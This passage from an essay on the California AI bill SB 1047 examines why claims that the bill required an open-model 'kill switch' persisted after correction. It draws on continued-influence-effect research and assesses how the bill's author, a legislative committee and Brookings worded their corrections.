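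The case against Li is weaker still. It is fair to criticize her essay for not disclosing her tie to the firm, but the omission does not show that she knew her description was wrong. Marcus assumed that she wrote in good faith, and Brookings thought the text too ambiguous to call her claim a clear misrepresentation. Lovely's own article named two critics, Timothy B. Lee and Dean Ball, as arguing honestly.

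In June, thezvi wrote that the 5 June amendments had made the exception for open weights "impossible to miss", so everyone would now see who kept repeating the old claim. His test of honesty would have been a good one if the amended wording had lasted, but after the rewrite of 20 June, honest critics could again cite the bill's text.

### Why corrected claims keep their influence

Psychologists have found that people often keep using a false claim in their reasoning after reading a correction, even when they remember the correction. They call this the continued influence effect.

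Johnson and Seifert tested the continued influence effect in experiments reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that a closet near where the fire started held oil paint and gas cylinders. Some later read that the closet had been empty. Everyone then answered questions such as what might have caused the explosions. Most of those who had read the correction could recall it, but they still blamed the paint and gas much more often than people who had never read about them.

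In a further experiment, participants who also learned of evidence of arson relied on the paint and gas much less. The usual explanation is that a denial alone leaves the event unexplained, so people keep using the only cause they have.

Later researchers pooled many such experiments and reached different estimates of how much a claim still influences people after it is corrected. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a large effect, but people who had read the claim and its correction still differed from people who had read neither by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) found a much smaller remaining influence across 32 studies, a correlation of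 0.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The two teams included different studies and measures, which probably explains much of the gap.

The meta-analyses agree more about what makes corrections work. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better if they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from whoever had made the original claim. They worked worse if the claim had a credible source, if people had heard it repeatedly, or if the correction came late. *How to Unring the Bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) compared types of correction across 65 studies. Corrections that gave people a more coherent account had a correlation of 0.55 with reduced belief, compared with 0.25 for fact-checks and 0.14 for appeals to a source's credibility.

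Based on this kind of research, *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky et al., 2020) recommends stating the fact first, warning that a myth is coming, mentioning the myth once, explaining why it misleads people, and then repeating the fact.

### How far this applies to SB 1047

The laboratory findings are only a rough guide to a fight over a bill. Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a correlation of 0.48 with reduced belief when researchers invented the false claim, but only 0.14 when it came from real life. The correlation for political claims was 0.15.

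In the warehouse experiments, the closet was empty throughout, but the bill's shutdown definition changed three times in seven months. A critic who repeated an old description might have accurately remembered an earlier version. The correction was also doubtful for most of the summer. Wiener called the limit "crystal clear" while the definition still had a gap, so someone who checked his claim against the bill had good reason not to accept it.

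The effect also applies only to people who have seen a correction. Pelosi and the reporters at Ars Technica may never have read Wiener's letters. Two of the critics Wiener wrote to directly do not fit the laboratory pattern well. Lofgren left the kill switch out of her next letter, and Andreessen Horowitz answered with an argument about the text. Lobbyists also choose arguments for their effect on legislators, which an experiment on memory cannot measure.

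The research makes it plausible that the description lasted among casual readers because they heard a vivid phrase several times from credible people and saw the correction late, if at all. Nobody has tested whether this happened with SB 1047.

### How the corrections were written

Most of the corrections said that the duty did not cover open models, but few explained what it did cover in concrete terms, or why so many people had misread it.

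| Correction (2024) | What it offered instead | Whether it explained the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, June | A capability that developers could build into hardware | Partly; it noted that the earlier exclusions had caused complaints |
| Wiener to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, 1 July | An "emergency shutdown provision" for models under the developer's control | No |
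| Wiener to Lofgren, 11 August | A duty that ended when the developer no longer possessed the model | No |
| Marcus to Li, August | A switch that did not apply outside the developer's control | No |
| Brookings, 27 September | A switch for copies under the developer's control | Yes; it described the gap in the June text |

The committee came closest to offering a replacement when it described a switch on a machine, which is easy to imagine and plainly different from a switch in a file. But this explanation was a single sentence near the end of a long commentary. In the summary at the front, which more people would have read, the committee promised that downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch". That repeated the phrase and left a careful reader wondering whether they might contain one that was not immutable.

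Wiener's letters gave the subject little prominence. His 1 July letter dealt with it last, after claims about prison, start-ups and companies leaving the state. In his reply to Lofgren it was the fifth of seven points, under a heading containing the words "Kill Switch". Repeating the phrase was probably not a serious mistake, since the *Handbook* recommends naming a myth once. The larger problem was that he called the phrase misleading without describing what a shutdown would look like, such as a company turning off its own servers.

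Supporters also said little when the correction finally became accurate. The open-source section of the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* listed three changes, two about fine-tuning and one about public computing. The overview did not mention the new definition of full shutdown, although it reported that the bill no longer named shutdown and deletion as court remedies. The definition may have come in a later amendment, but in that case it needed its own announcement.

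Brookings published its correction only two days before the veto, and it answered an argument that Li had not made in her essay. She had written that people would fear losing the programs they downloaded, but Brookings described her as saying that developers cannot control models after release. Wiener's replies had a similar problem, because he told developers that they had no duty to shut down an open model, while a start-up wanted to know whether anybody could switch off its copy. Only the committee addressed that worry directly.

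Li herself may have been best placed to correct the claim, given Walter and Tukachinsky's finding about corrections from the original source. Marcus asked her to reconsider. Wiener's best chance to correct it was probably in July. He could have told critics that a company had to be able to turn off its own copies, but that nobody could use the bill to turn off a copy that a start-up had downloaded to its own machines. He could also have admitted that the June wording left this unclear and promised to fix it. That admission would have required an awkward paragraph, but it would have taken away Andreessen Horowitz's best reply.
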